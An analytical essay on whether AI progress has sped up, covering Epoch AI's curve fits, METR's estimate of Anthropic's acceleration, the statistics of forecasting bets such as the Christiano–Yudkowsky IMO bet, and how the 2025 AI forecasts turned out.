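A line with one break will nearly always fit past data better than a line with none. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore judged curves by how well they predicted scores that weren't used to fit them. It fitted eight curves to the early data, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbolic curve, which becomes infinite on a particular date. It recorded each curve's errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The first index forecasts used data up to June 2024.

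They did this for the index, METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, progress had clearly sped up compared with a straight line fitted from 2023 onwards. The best forecasts came from two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

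The analysts also checked whether the result depended on how they prepared the data. Using only record-setting models can make progress look faster when companies release models more often, so one version filled in daily scores by drawing straight lines between records. This did not change the main conclusions. They then removed one observation at a time to see whether a different curve would fit best. Several upward-bending curves did almost as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI said it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The Bayesian reanalysis reached much the same conclusion by a different method.

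Dividing models by type is less open to abuse than searching for the best date, because anyone can check whether a model is a reasoning model without looking at its score. But it doesn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, from those of more computing per answer, because companies began using more of both in the same few months.

Together, the three measures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they include many of the same models and focus on programming and mathematics. WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers haven't trained as heavily for that setting. But WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration could easily have missed a real change.

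A jump and a faster rate are hard to separate in a short window. If scores jump by *J* points halfway through a window of *T* years, and models are evenly spread, a single line fitted to them is too steep by

1.5 × *J*/*T*

A 6-point jump halfway through two years of scores adds 4.5 points a year to the fitted rate, even though scores rise at the same rate before and after the jump. Someone who bets that the fitted rate will continue would expect those extra points every year.

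### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, the same ambiguity mattered for a much larger claim, METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

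METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

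The ratio depends as much on the earlier rate as on the recent one. Anthropic's analysis for Claude Opus 4.7 had fitted a slope of 13.6 AECI points a year to the company's leading models up to Opus 4.6. If that was the earlier rate, a 1.9-fold speed-up means about 26 points a year. If Anthropic's normal pace was 17 points a year, the same recent scores would give a ratio of only 1.5. METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, in which case METR would be overestimating the acceleration.

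METR's overall judgement compares the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch found faster growth starting in April 2024, at almost the same time as that period began, so METR's speed-up would come on top of Epoch's. However, Epoch tracked the best model from any company, while METR tracked one company.

The estimate includes models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026 respectively, and an older model called Unreleased 2022. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and that METR explained its own figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models.

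METR repeated the analysis with other reasonable choices and got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. This range is wider than the statistical interval, and its low end is close to no change. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate its acceleration and make 1.9 too high. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR's data don't show which explanation is right.

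METR also lists reasons it might be underestimating the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. But it might instead be overestimating the acceleration, because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where progress has been fastest.

Other evidence at Anthropic pointed the same way but was harder to interpret. In informal polls, staff with the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration.

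Anthropic's redactions removed most of the key evidence from a roughly 100-page report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions but accepts that they make the work harder to check. He also agrees with many of METR's conclusions and promises that Anthropic will publish its own analysis.

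An outsider has no good reason to treat METR's redacted evidence as stronger or weaker than the index. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations and that people on its team disagreed. Still, the blog thezvi may be right to infer that the index is only the part of the case METR could publish and that the hidden part is stronger.

### A threshold inside the interval

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration that works much like a bet on this ratio. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, overall progress must be, or be expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more compute or other inputs.

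Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra read METR's report as showing that the company had already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle their disagreement. METR's baseline was also the average rate over a period, whereas the policy's is the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had an earlier stretch that was faster than METR's average, the ratio under the policy would be lower.

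After the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combined METR's doubling with its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. They all now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Before the report, the forecaster among them who expected it soonest had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

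In a later post, thezvi asked whether people should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months. It is reasonable to question how much people changed their minds, but an outside group's measurement is better evidence than a company's description of itself.

### One step, or a faster rate

Critics of the acceleration claim had a simpler explanation for the public models' scores. They argued that Anthropic's scores took a single step up with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and otherwise rose at the old rate.

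Anthropic's own figures gave some support to the reading that this was a one-off step. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line fitted to Anthropic's leading models up to Opus 4.6. The later Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, within the error of the old trend. A one-off step could happen if, for example, Anthropic had started training a larger class of model while its smaller models improved as before.

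We can use the formula for a jump to estimate how much of METR's result such a step could explain. If a 5.8-point step came halfway through the year after October 2025, and scores otherwise kept rising at 13.6 points a year, a line fitted to that year's scores would rise by 22.3 points a year, or 1.6 times the old rate. This is lower than METR's estimate but still inside its interval.

The two readings make different predictions about later models. A single step becomes less important as the window grows, while a faster rate keeps adding points:

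| Fitted from October 2025 to | Ratio if there was one step | Ratio if the rate rose 1.9-fold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| April 2027 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| October 2027 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The estimates so far count against the one-step reading. According to thezvi, Anthropic's estimate in the document for Claude Opus 5.5 was at least 1.5, and it rose to 1.7 and then 1.9 as newer models were added. If nothing had changed since Mythos, adding those models should have lowered the estimate. thezvi concludes that the one-step reading was a valid claim about the public models but that the internal models rule it out.

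That conclusion is probably too strong. Models 2, 3 and 4 come from one company and finished training within about three months of each other. If they share data or methods that suit the benchmarks in AECI, they are closer to one new observation than to three.

Including unreleased models could also bias the comparison if analysts treat the two periods differently. Suppose Anthropic usually releases a model two months after training it. If an analyst dated the older models by release and the newest by the end of training, the last year would include two extra months of ordinary progress, which alone would make that year's progress look 17% faster. To avoid this bias, analysts need to use the same kind of date throughout and include the strong internal models of 2024 and 2025 as well as those of 2026.

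Scores for those older internal models would be the quickest test of the two explanations, because Anthropic may already have the scores. Comparing models of similar size and training cost would also help. If research in general has sped up, each new small model should beat its predecessor by more than before. If Mythos's gain was a one-off that came from its size, smaller models should still be improving at the old rate, as Opus 4.7 seemed to be.

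The remaining evidence will come once the public can use Models 2 to 4 or their successors, because outside testers can then score them on benchmarks that Anthropic didn't choose. Starting from the same score in October 2026, the two readings' predictions for Anthropic's best model would differ by about 6 AECI points by April 2027 and about 12 by October 2027. Until those models are public, a bet on a public record excludes the models that provide the strongest evidence of acceleration, so "no" can win even if the acceleration is real.

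## How much one settled bet shows

Even a "no" that everyone accepts can be weak evidence about whether AI progress has sped up, because it might be almost as likely either way. A result supports one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it was more probable under that hypothesis. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the result's probability if one hypothesis is true by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose someone gave faster progress a one in five chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then saw a result that was twice as likely if progress had sped up as if it hadn't. They should move to odds of 2 to 4, a one in three chance.

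### Four months against seven

Carla thinks the record time horizon doubles every four months, and Dan thinks it doubles every seven. The record is now 5 hours. They bet on what it will be in 12 months and put the threshold midway between their forecasts, measured in doublings.

Carla expects 12/4 = 3 doublings, which would take the record to 40 hours. Dan expects 12/7 = 1.71 doublings, or about 16 hours. The midpoint is 2.36 doublings, or about 26 hours.

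If the starting and ending scores have unrelated random errors of 0.5 doublings each, the error in the measured growth is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 doublings. METR's intervals imply errors of roughly 0.5 doublings for recent models.

If Carla is right, the true growth is 0.64 doublings above the threshold, which is 0.64/0.71 = 0.91 standard errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the measured growth will then be above the threshold 82% of the time. If Dan is right, the true growth is just as far below the threshold, so Carla wins by luck 18% of the time. A win for Carla therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.82/0.18, or 4.5.

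For a bet that lasts *T* months, the chance that the right side wins is

Φ(*T* × (1/4 − 1/7)/(2 × 0.71))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than *z* standard errors above its mean. The last column of the table gives the number of independent bets needed to reach a combined ratio of 20 to 1, enough to move someone from 50% to 95%.

| Length of bet | Threshold | Chance that the right side wins | Likelihood ratio | Bets needed for 20 to 1, on average |
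|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.5 hours | 59% | 1.4 | 46 |
| 6 months | 11 hours | 68% | 2.1 | 12 |
| 12 months | 26 hours | 82% | 4.5 | 3 |

A three-month bet is close to a coin toss. If Carla wins one, a neutral observer should raise the probability that her view is right from 50% to 59%.

### How many bets it takes

The ratios of independent bets multiply, so their logarithms add up. If the right side wins with probability *p*, each win adds ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) in its favour and each loss subtracts the same amount. The average gain per bet is

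(2*p* − 1) × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

For a six-month bet this is 0.35 × 0.73, or 0.26. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, and 3.0/0.26 is about 12.

That is only an average. If Carla is right and they make 12 six-month bets, she has about a two in three chance of winning at least eight, which would give a ratio of roughly 19 to 1 or better. She also has a one in six chance of winning six or fewer, which would leave the evidence evenly balanced or against her.

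Over the same period, a few long bets give more evidence than many short ones. In three years, Carla and Dan could settle twelve three-month bets in a row or three 12-month bets. Even if the errors in each bet were independent, the twelve short bets together would give a typical ratio of 2.2, compared with about 18 for the three long ones. The errors wouldn't be independent, because each bet would start from the score that ended the one before, so a lucky score that won Carla one bet would make the next harder to win.

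How much a bet shows depends only on the gap between the forecasts divided by the error, so halving the error helps as much as doubling the bet's length. If the error at each end were 0.25 doublings, a six-month bet would have a ratio of 4.5, the same as the 12-month bet in the table.

The ratio compares only the two hypotheses the bettors chose. If the record really doubles about every five months, Carla and Dan would each win the 12-month bet about half the time, and the result would favour one wrong view over another.

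### Thresholds that both sides expect to pass

Suppose the 12-month threshold were 8 hours instead of 26. The record would have a more than 99.9% chance of passing it if Carla is right and a 93% chance if Dan is. A "yes" would favour Carla by only 1.08 to 1, so an observer would learn almost nothing from it. A "no" would favour Dan by about 140 to 1, but even Dan gives it only a 7% chance.

Someone who lists many successful forecasts of this kind therefore hasn't shown that their view is better than a rival's. To judge such a record, you need to know what the rival would have forecast for the same questions.

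### Ten benchmarks are not ten bets

Carla and Dan could get their 12 bets quickly by betting on 12 benchmarks at once, but a strong new model tends to do well on all of them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* recounts that Google reported record scores on nineteen benchmarks when it released Gemini 3, so that one release could have settled nineteen bets the same way.

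If *n* results have equal errors and a correlation of *r* between each pair, their average is only as precise as the average of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent results. Ten bets with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.7 independent ones, and ten with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8. At a correlation of 0.73, they are worth 1.3, and a hundred would hardly be worth more.

The figure of 0.73 comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, which compared how benchmarks rank the same models. It is the median correlation across all pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac also found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models.

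Statisticians often describe this pattern with a general factor, a single underlying quantity that moves all the scores together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models. Epoch AI used benchmarks created since 2023 and estimated that one factor accounted for about half.

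These numbers probably overstate the problem for bettors. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, which raises the correlations. That shared rise is the trend Carla and Dan are trying to measure. Their bets are redundant only to the extent that scores depart from the trend together, for example because one company's best model came out a week before the deadline. Nobody in these sources measured how strongly those departures are correlated. The correlation is probably lower than 0.73, but even at 0.3, ten bets would provide less evidence than three independent ones.

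The general factor may also be weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The second figure comes from just four models, and Krakauer says there is too little data to confirm a change.

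Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the pattern: models might have one deep ability that helps with everything, or developers might improve many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. In the second case, bets on different benchmarks could have different outcomes if a company changed its priorities. Epoch AI found a faint sign of this in a second factor, on which Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. Models that scored high on this factor tended to do well at operating computers and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. A bet on computer use and a bet on advanced mathematics therefore probably give more information together than two bets on coding would.

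Bets on different periods also provide separate evidence, since the scores of different models determine their results. Settling them all takes longer, and a fault in the benchmark would affect every one.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI, looked for something to bet on and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In this yearly contest, the world's best school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. Christiano set out their forecasts in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They forecast whether, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be able to win a gold medal under the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano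 later treated as exactly 16%.

The answer came in July 2025, in the last of the four years. On 21 July, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's system had solved five of the six problems within the time limit. Olympiad coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42, exactly the score needed for gold. OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier, based on grading by three former medallists. The Manifold market on the forecasts resolved "yes", and Christiano confirmed it.

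The likelihood ratio is 0.16/0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, or one bit, as Christiano had calculated in advance. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84 = 1.1 in Christiano's favour, or about an eighth of a bit. Both men thought it much more likely that no AI would win gold. If Yudkowsky's 16% was the right probability, it would take nearly 90 independent forecasts like this one to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 on average. If Christiano's 8% was right, it would take over 100.

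Christiano also wrote down how a "yes" would change his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in AI's power, from 30% to 50%. These changes multiply the odds by about 2 and 2.3. He added that the result would be little evidence about whether trends are a good guide to AI progress, since theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate.

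One reader objected that a ratio of 2 was far too strong for judging the two forecasters, because neither had spent much time on the question, and suggested about 1.05 instead. Christiano largely agreed. He had first written that an observer who gave the two equal weight should now give Yudkowsky twice as much, but he moved this to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much. The ratio of 2 is correct for comparing the two stated numbers, but it overstates the evidence about each forecaster's whole view of AI, because the numbers also came from a few hours' thought about Olympiad problems.

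The two men may have forecast different events. Yudkowsky's 16% was for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". In a long comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that he would probably have said 10% if attempts at the 2025 problems were allowed until the end of that year, which would make the ratio between their forecasts only 1.6. Requiring a system that some of the public could use would have reversed the outcome. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) had that requirement and resolved "no".

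Yudkowsky's win also doesn't mean that 16% was a good forecast. Soon after the Manifold market opened, one trader reported betting its price down from 58% to 40%. The result favors a 40% forecast over Yudkowsky's by 2.5 to 1 and over Christiano's by 5 to 1.

### Luck over six problems

A contest with six problems leaves a lot to chance. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings from Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, which run from about 5 (easiest) to 50 (hardest). In 2025, five problems were rated 25 or lower and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other year since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or lower. Both AI systems solved the five easier problems and failed the sixth. They might have missed gold with the same ability if one of the five had been a typical hard problem.

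The bet covered four years, so "yes" had several chances to win by such luck. Christiano thought a system able to solve only the more mechanical problems could win gold in 10% to 20% of years. If such a system had existed throughout, with a 15% chance each year, its chance of winning gold at least once in the four years would have been 48%.

Epoch AI argued that the medals revealed little about new abilities. Google had already announced in May that Deep Think had solved a US olympiad problem rated 30, so a close observer had seen most of the evidence before July. This doesn't conflict with the ratio of 2, which applies to forecasts from 2022, because observers who updated more recently learn less from the settlement.

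According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the medal itself mattered less than the fact that general-purpose language models had won it without tools. Christiano had expected that any gold would probably come from a more traditional theorem-proving program in an easy year. His forecast was only about the medal, so the most surprising part of the news, the kind of system that won it, did not affect who won the bet.

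The same post quotes a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that students who might miss a bronze medal could reliably reach gold if they had several days, outside help, or a team leader who submitted only their best attempts. In a comment written before the 2025 contest, Christiano had already required the system to finish within the time limit and said that a company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the one that won. Without those rules, "gold" could have covered very different levels of ability.

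### Other ways to write the bet

The single threshold in Carla and Dan's 12-month bet is easy to write and to settle, but the result doesn't show the margin of victory. If the measured growth is 2.5 doublings, to 28 hours, the ratio for that exact result is only 1.4 in Carla's favour. If it is 3.5 doublings, to 57 hours, the ratio is 19. An observer who hears only that Carla won has to use a ratio of 4.5 in both cases.

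They could instead bet on a ladder of thresholds at 16, 26 and 42 hours. A record above 42 hours would favour Carla by about 16 to 1, and one between 26 and 42 hours by only 2.3 to 1. The ladder reduces the average number of bets needed to reach 20 to 1 from 3.1 to 2.2. However, each threshold needs its own odds, and some of the prices may mean little in a market with few traders. The thresholds also all depend on one measurement, so winning all three doesn't count as winning three separate bets.

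A bet that pays in proportion to the result uses all the information in the score. Dan might pay Carla $100 for every doubling above 2.36, and she might pay him $100 for every doubling below it. This brings the average down to 1.8 bets. They should count doublings rather than hours, because otherwise a single very long horizon could cost Dan a huge amount, while a very short one could cost Carla little. An odd measurement can still be expensive. METR's lowest and highest figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ in how they treat cheating, are at least 4.6 doublings apart, so the choice between them would change the payment by at least $460. A cap on payments would limit such losses. This design also fails when METR gives only a minimum, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview, because nobody can work out how much Dan owes.

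A fitted slope also uses the records between the start and the end. With five evenly spaced records, this lowers the standard error of the growth rate from 0.71 to 0.63 doublings a year and raises the ratio for a single midway threshold from 4.5 to 5.5. With ten records the ratio would be about 9, if they didn't share errors. But the bettors can't control how many records there will be, and a fitted slope is harder to reason about. In Manifold's market on METR's doubling time in 2026, one trader worked out that a result below three months would require a horizon of about 43 hours by late November, then corrected this to 85. Another kept asking how to turn a year-end forecast into a doubling time. That market also had a ladder of ten brackets. At one point its prices implied a 53% chance of a doubling time below four months and only a 5% chance of one above seven, so the traders would mostly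 have sided with Carla.

In the last design, Carla and Dan could choose a fixed, private set of tasks, test the best model on it now, and test the best model available in 12 months on the same tasks with the same harness, running each task several times. The shared tasks and repeated runs would both make the comparison more precise. If together they halved the error in the growth to 0.35 doublings, the right side would win 97% of the time and the ratio would be 28.

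| Design for the 12-month bet | Bets needed for 20 to 1, on average | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 3.1 | Ignores the margin of victory |
| Three thresholds | 2.2 | Needs odds for each threshold |
| Payment in proportion | 1.8 | One faulty score can cost a lot |
| Fitted slope, five records | 2.6 | Depends on releases and is hard to forecast |
| Frozen tasks, error halved | 1.0 | Testing costs money, and the tasks may become too easy |

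The figure for frozen tasks is the least certain, because nobody knows how much the errors of two models a year apart would cancel. The tasks would have to be hard enough to challenge a model with eight times today's horizon, and someone would have to keep them from developers for a year. But bettors can combine the designs. Two people who can afford the testing would probably do best with proportional payment, with a cap, on a frozen set of tasks. For everyone else, a ladder on published scores gives most of the benefit at little cost.

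### Arguments for and against short bets

Writing a bet forces people to make vague claims precise, which can be useful before anyone wins. Early in his conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano thought Olympiad gold was "significantly more than 5 years away". He then looked at problems and the scores needed for medals, and revised his estimate a lot within the same week, without any new AI result. He attributed his original error to overestimating how hard tasks in his own field are for machines.

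Two people looking for a bet can also find that they disagree less than they thought, or about something they can't test soon. Yudkowsky named several events that he considered more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. None was likely to be decided within a few years. Christiano wrote that many questions were closer to their real disagreement, but that they hadn't managed to find a bet on any of them. So a short bet may be about something easy to settle rather than what matters most.

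Short bets reward calibration, meaning that events a person gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A bettor who is 95% sure when 70% would be right will accept bad odds and lose money over time. Because short bets settle quickly, a bettor can make enough of them to notice this pattern.

Risk aversion makes it harder to read beliefs from bets. Suppose someone with $10,000 in savings is 60% sure that they're right, and a rival offers to bet $5,000 at even odds. Taking the bet would gain them $1,000 on average. But if losing half their savings would hurt as much as doubling them would help, they should refuse unless they are more than 63% sure. Turning down the bet therefore doesn't show that they doubt their view.

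With a stake of $100, the same person should accept at barely more than 50%, so small stakes mostly solve this problem. But people may not think carefully about $100, and losing it won't change many minds. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the person who went on to lose the bet asked, among other things, how to turn winning such bets into "people actually updating". Reputation can matter more than the money. Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no cash, yet people were still discussing their forecasts more than three years later.

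A reader of Christiano's post suggested how to size the stakes. Christiano and Yudkowsky each start with 1,000 points, and Christiano risks 333 against Yudkowsky's 37, at odds of 9 to 1. A gold medal would leave Yudkowsky with twice Christiano's points, and no medal would leave Christiano about 8% ahead. The ratio of their points would then closely match the likelihood ratio for either outcome, without either man having to risk his savings.

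The most serious objection to judging a forecaster by one settled bet is that the result may be luck. Someone who wins 60% of even-odds bets would need about 150 independent bets to provide, on average, 20-to-1 evidence that they do better than a coin toss. Few people will settle that many bets on AI. The bets they settle also aren't a random sample of their opinions. Christiano noted that Yudkowsky had picked the question on which they disagreed most, so it was more likely than most to be one that Christiano had got wrong.

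Scoring a forecaster's probabilities instead of counting wins helps, because the forecaster can answer dozens of questions without finding an opponent for each. But the extra questions add little if one model release decides most of the answers.

METR's or Epoch AI's scores show just as much about AI whether or not anyone bets on them. But people who see a result before stating a forecast can easily persuade themselves that their view predicted it, and then there is no honest way to calculate a ratio. Christiano's most useful step cost no money. More than three years before the medal, he published both probabilities and how far each outcome should change his view.

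## How past bets and forecasts came out

Hundreds of people also submitted forecasts to AI Digest's survey on AI progress in 2025, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. When it opened, there was a lot of debate about whether AI progress had hit a wall, according to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025).

Epoch AI analysed the results with the organisers. The 421 forecasters came mainly through AI Digest's posts on X and its monthly newsletter. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, most of them five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction. Because most of the forecasters followed AI closely and expected a lot from it, their results are weak evidence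 of how other groups would have done.

| Benchmark | Score given at the start | Score after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

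The forecasters were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and much too low on Cybench. They did worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

### Trouble with the starting scores and results

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because of luck. OpenAI announced o3 in the middle of the survey, and its reported score of 24% was already higher than the median forecast respondents had given for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. Combining the two groups produced the overall median of 40%. If everyone had answered in January, the survey would have shown forecasters overestimating progress in mathematics.

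The date people answered also affected their rankings. The AI Futures Project reports that its forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 overall, but 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3.

Some of the starting scores were wrong or disputed. Epoch AI gives 71.7% as the SWE-bench score after o3, but Binksmith and colleagues didn't count it because o3 had five attempts at each problem. By their rules, the record reached only 62% that December. They also told forecasters that the Cybench record was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecaster expected a 27-point rise, to 62%. The same rise from 45% would have given 72%, so the outdated starting score could explain half of the 20-point miss.

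The results used to settle forecasts can be incomplete too. The organisers settled the RE-Bench forecast with a score for Google's Gemini 3 Pro that covered only five of the seven tasks. If the model had averaged 0.8 on the other two, its full score would have been 1.04, below the median forecast of 1.1. An average of 1.4 would have raised the full score to 1.21, above it. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 on the benchmark, so the true record might have been higher still.

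Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The correction raised the forecasters' error from 6 points to 13. It would also have reversed the outcome of a bet on whether AI would match the computer science students who tried the original tasks, since they completed 72.4%. Even the corrected score isn't strictly comparable with the students' score, because an update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks.

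Forecasters whose predictions for SWE-bench Verified were too high may have misjudged the test rather than AI. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held the record near 80%, because other analyses had found faults in only 5% to 10% of the problems. OpenAI's audit then found that at least 82 of the 500 problems (16%) were faulty. That makes a ceiling in the mid-80s more plausible, and the median forecast of 88% may have been out of reach for a system that hadn't memorised the answers.

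The result of a forecasting question can depend on who resolves it. For example, forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high". In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the question ambiguous because OpenAI had replaced its rating system, but Epoch AI's final table lists it as a "yes".

### A threshold nobody came near

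Metaculus asked *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* The question drew 293 forecasters and resolved "no". The highest score was far below the threshold, at 40.7% in the survey's results and 49% in a note on the Metaculus page.

This "no" is weak evidence for one view over another. Epoch AI's analyst had considered a score of 75% by the end of 2025 a reasonable forecast. That forecast was off by more than 30 points, but someone who believed it could still have won by betting "no" on Metaculus.

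The threshold may also have been impossible to reach. One forecaster on Metaculus guessed that about 10% of the problems had errors, which would barely allow a score above 85%. Epoch AI's review in 2026 found errors in 42% of them. If half of those errors caused the scoring program to reject correct answers, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored 79%.

### Short and long timelines

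In the 2025 survey, people who expected artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything) in 2030 or earlier tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups did about equally well. On the AI research benchmarks, the average forecasting score was −0.014 for the group that expected it sooner and +0.059 for the other. Higher is better, and individuals on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 39% of the time.

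Even that test overstates the evidence, because it treats each forecaster as an independent observation when they all forecast the same five results. If Cybench had come out at 62% instead of 82%, many forecasters' scores would have changed together, and the other group might have been ahead.

The AI Futures Project notes that the forecasters had a median AGI timeline of 2030 and were about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030. But people who expected AGI later forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the same results would support their dates equally. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect AGI later because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters, rather than because they expect scores to rise slowly.

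### The bet against short timelines

Matthew Barnett lost a bet on benchmarks and still believed that transformative AI was decades away. In April 2022, someone had claimed on an online forum that there was more than a 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, replied by offering to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven things would happen. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026 and 3 to 1 in their favour for 2030. Barnett later reviewed each condition:

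| Condition | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|
| Above 80% on every subject in MMLU | The trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A training run using over 10³⁰ calculations, or hardware worth $1 billion | Likely if computing kept doubling every six months |
| Above 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Above 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Wrong programs could pass its checks |
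| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than people had claimed |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes | Still thought they were right |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Had set the bar too low |

Two people accepted the bets. A forum user called Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett said he expected to lose the 2030 bet, which was still worth taking if his chance of winning was above 25%.

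That margin disappeared within months. In mid-2022, Google's Minerva scored about 50% on MATH, where the previous record was 6.9%. Barnett lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, the break-even point for each. He conceded on 16 March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December.

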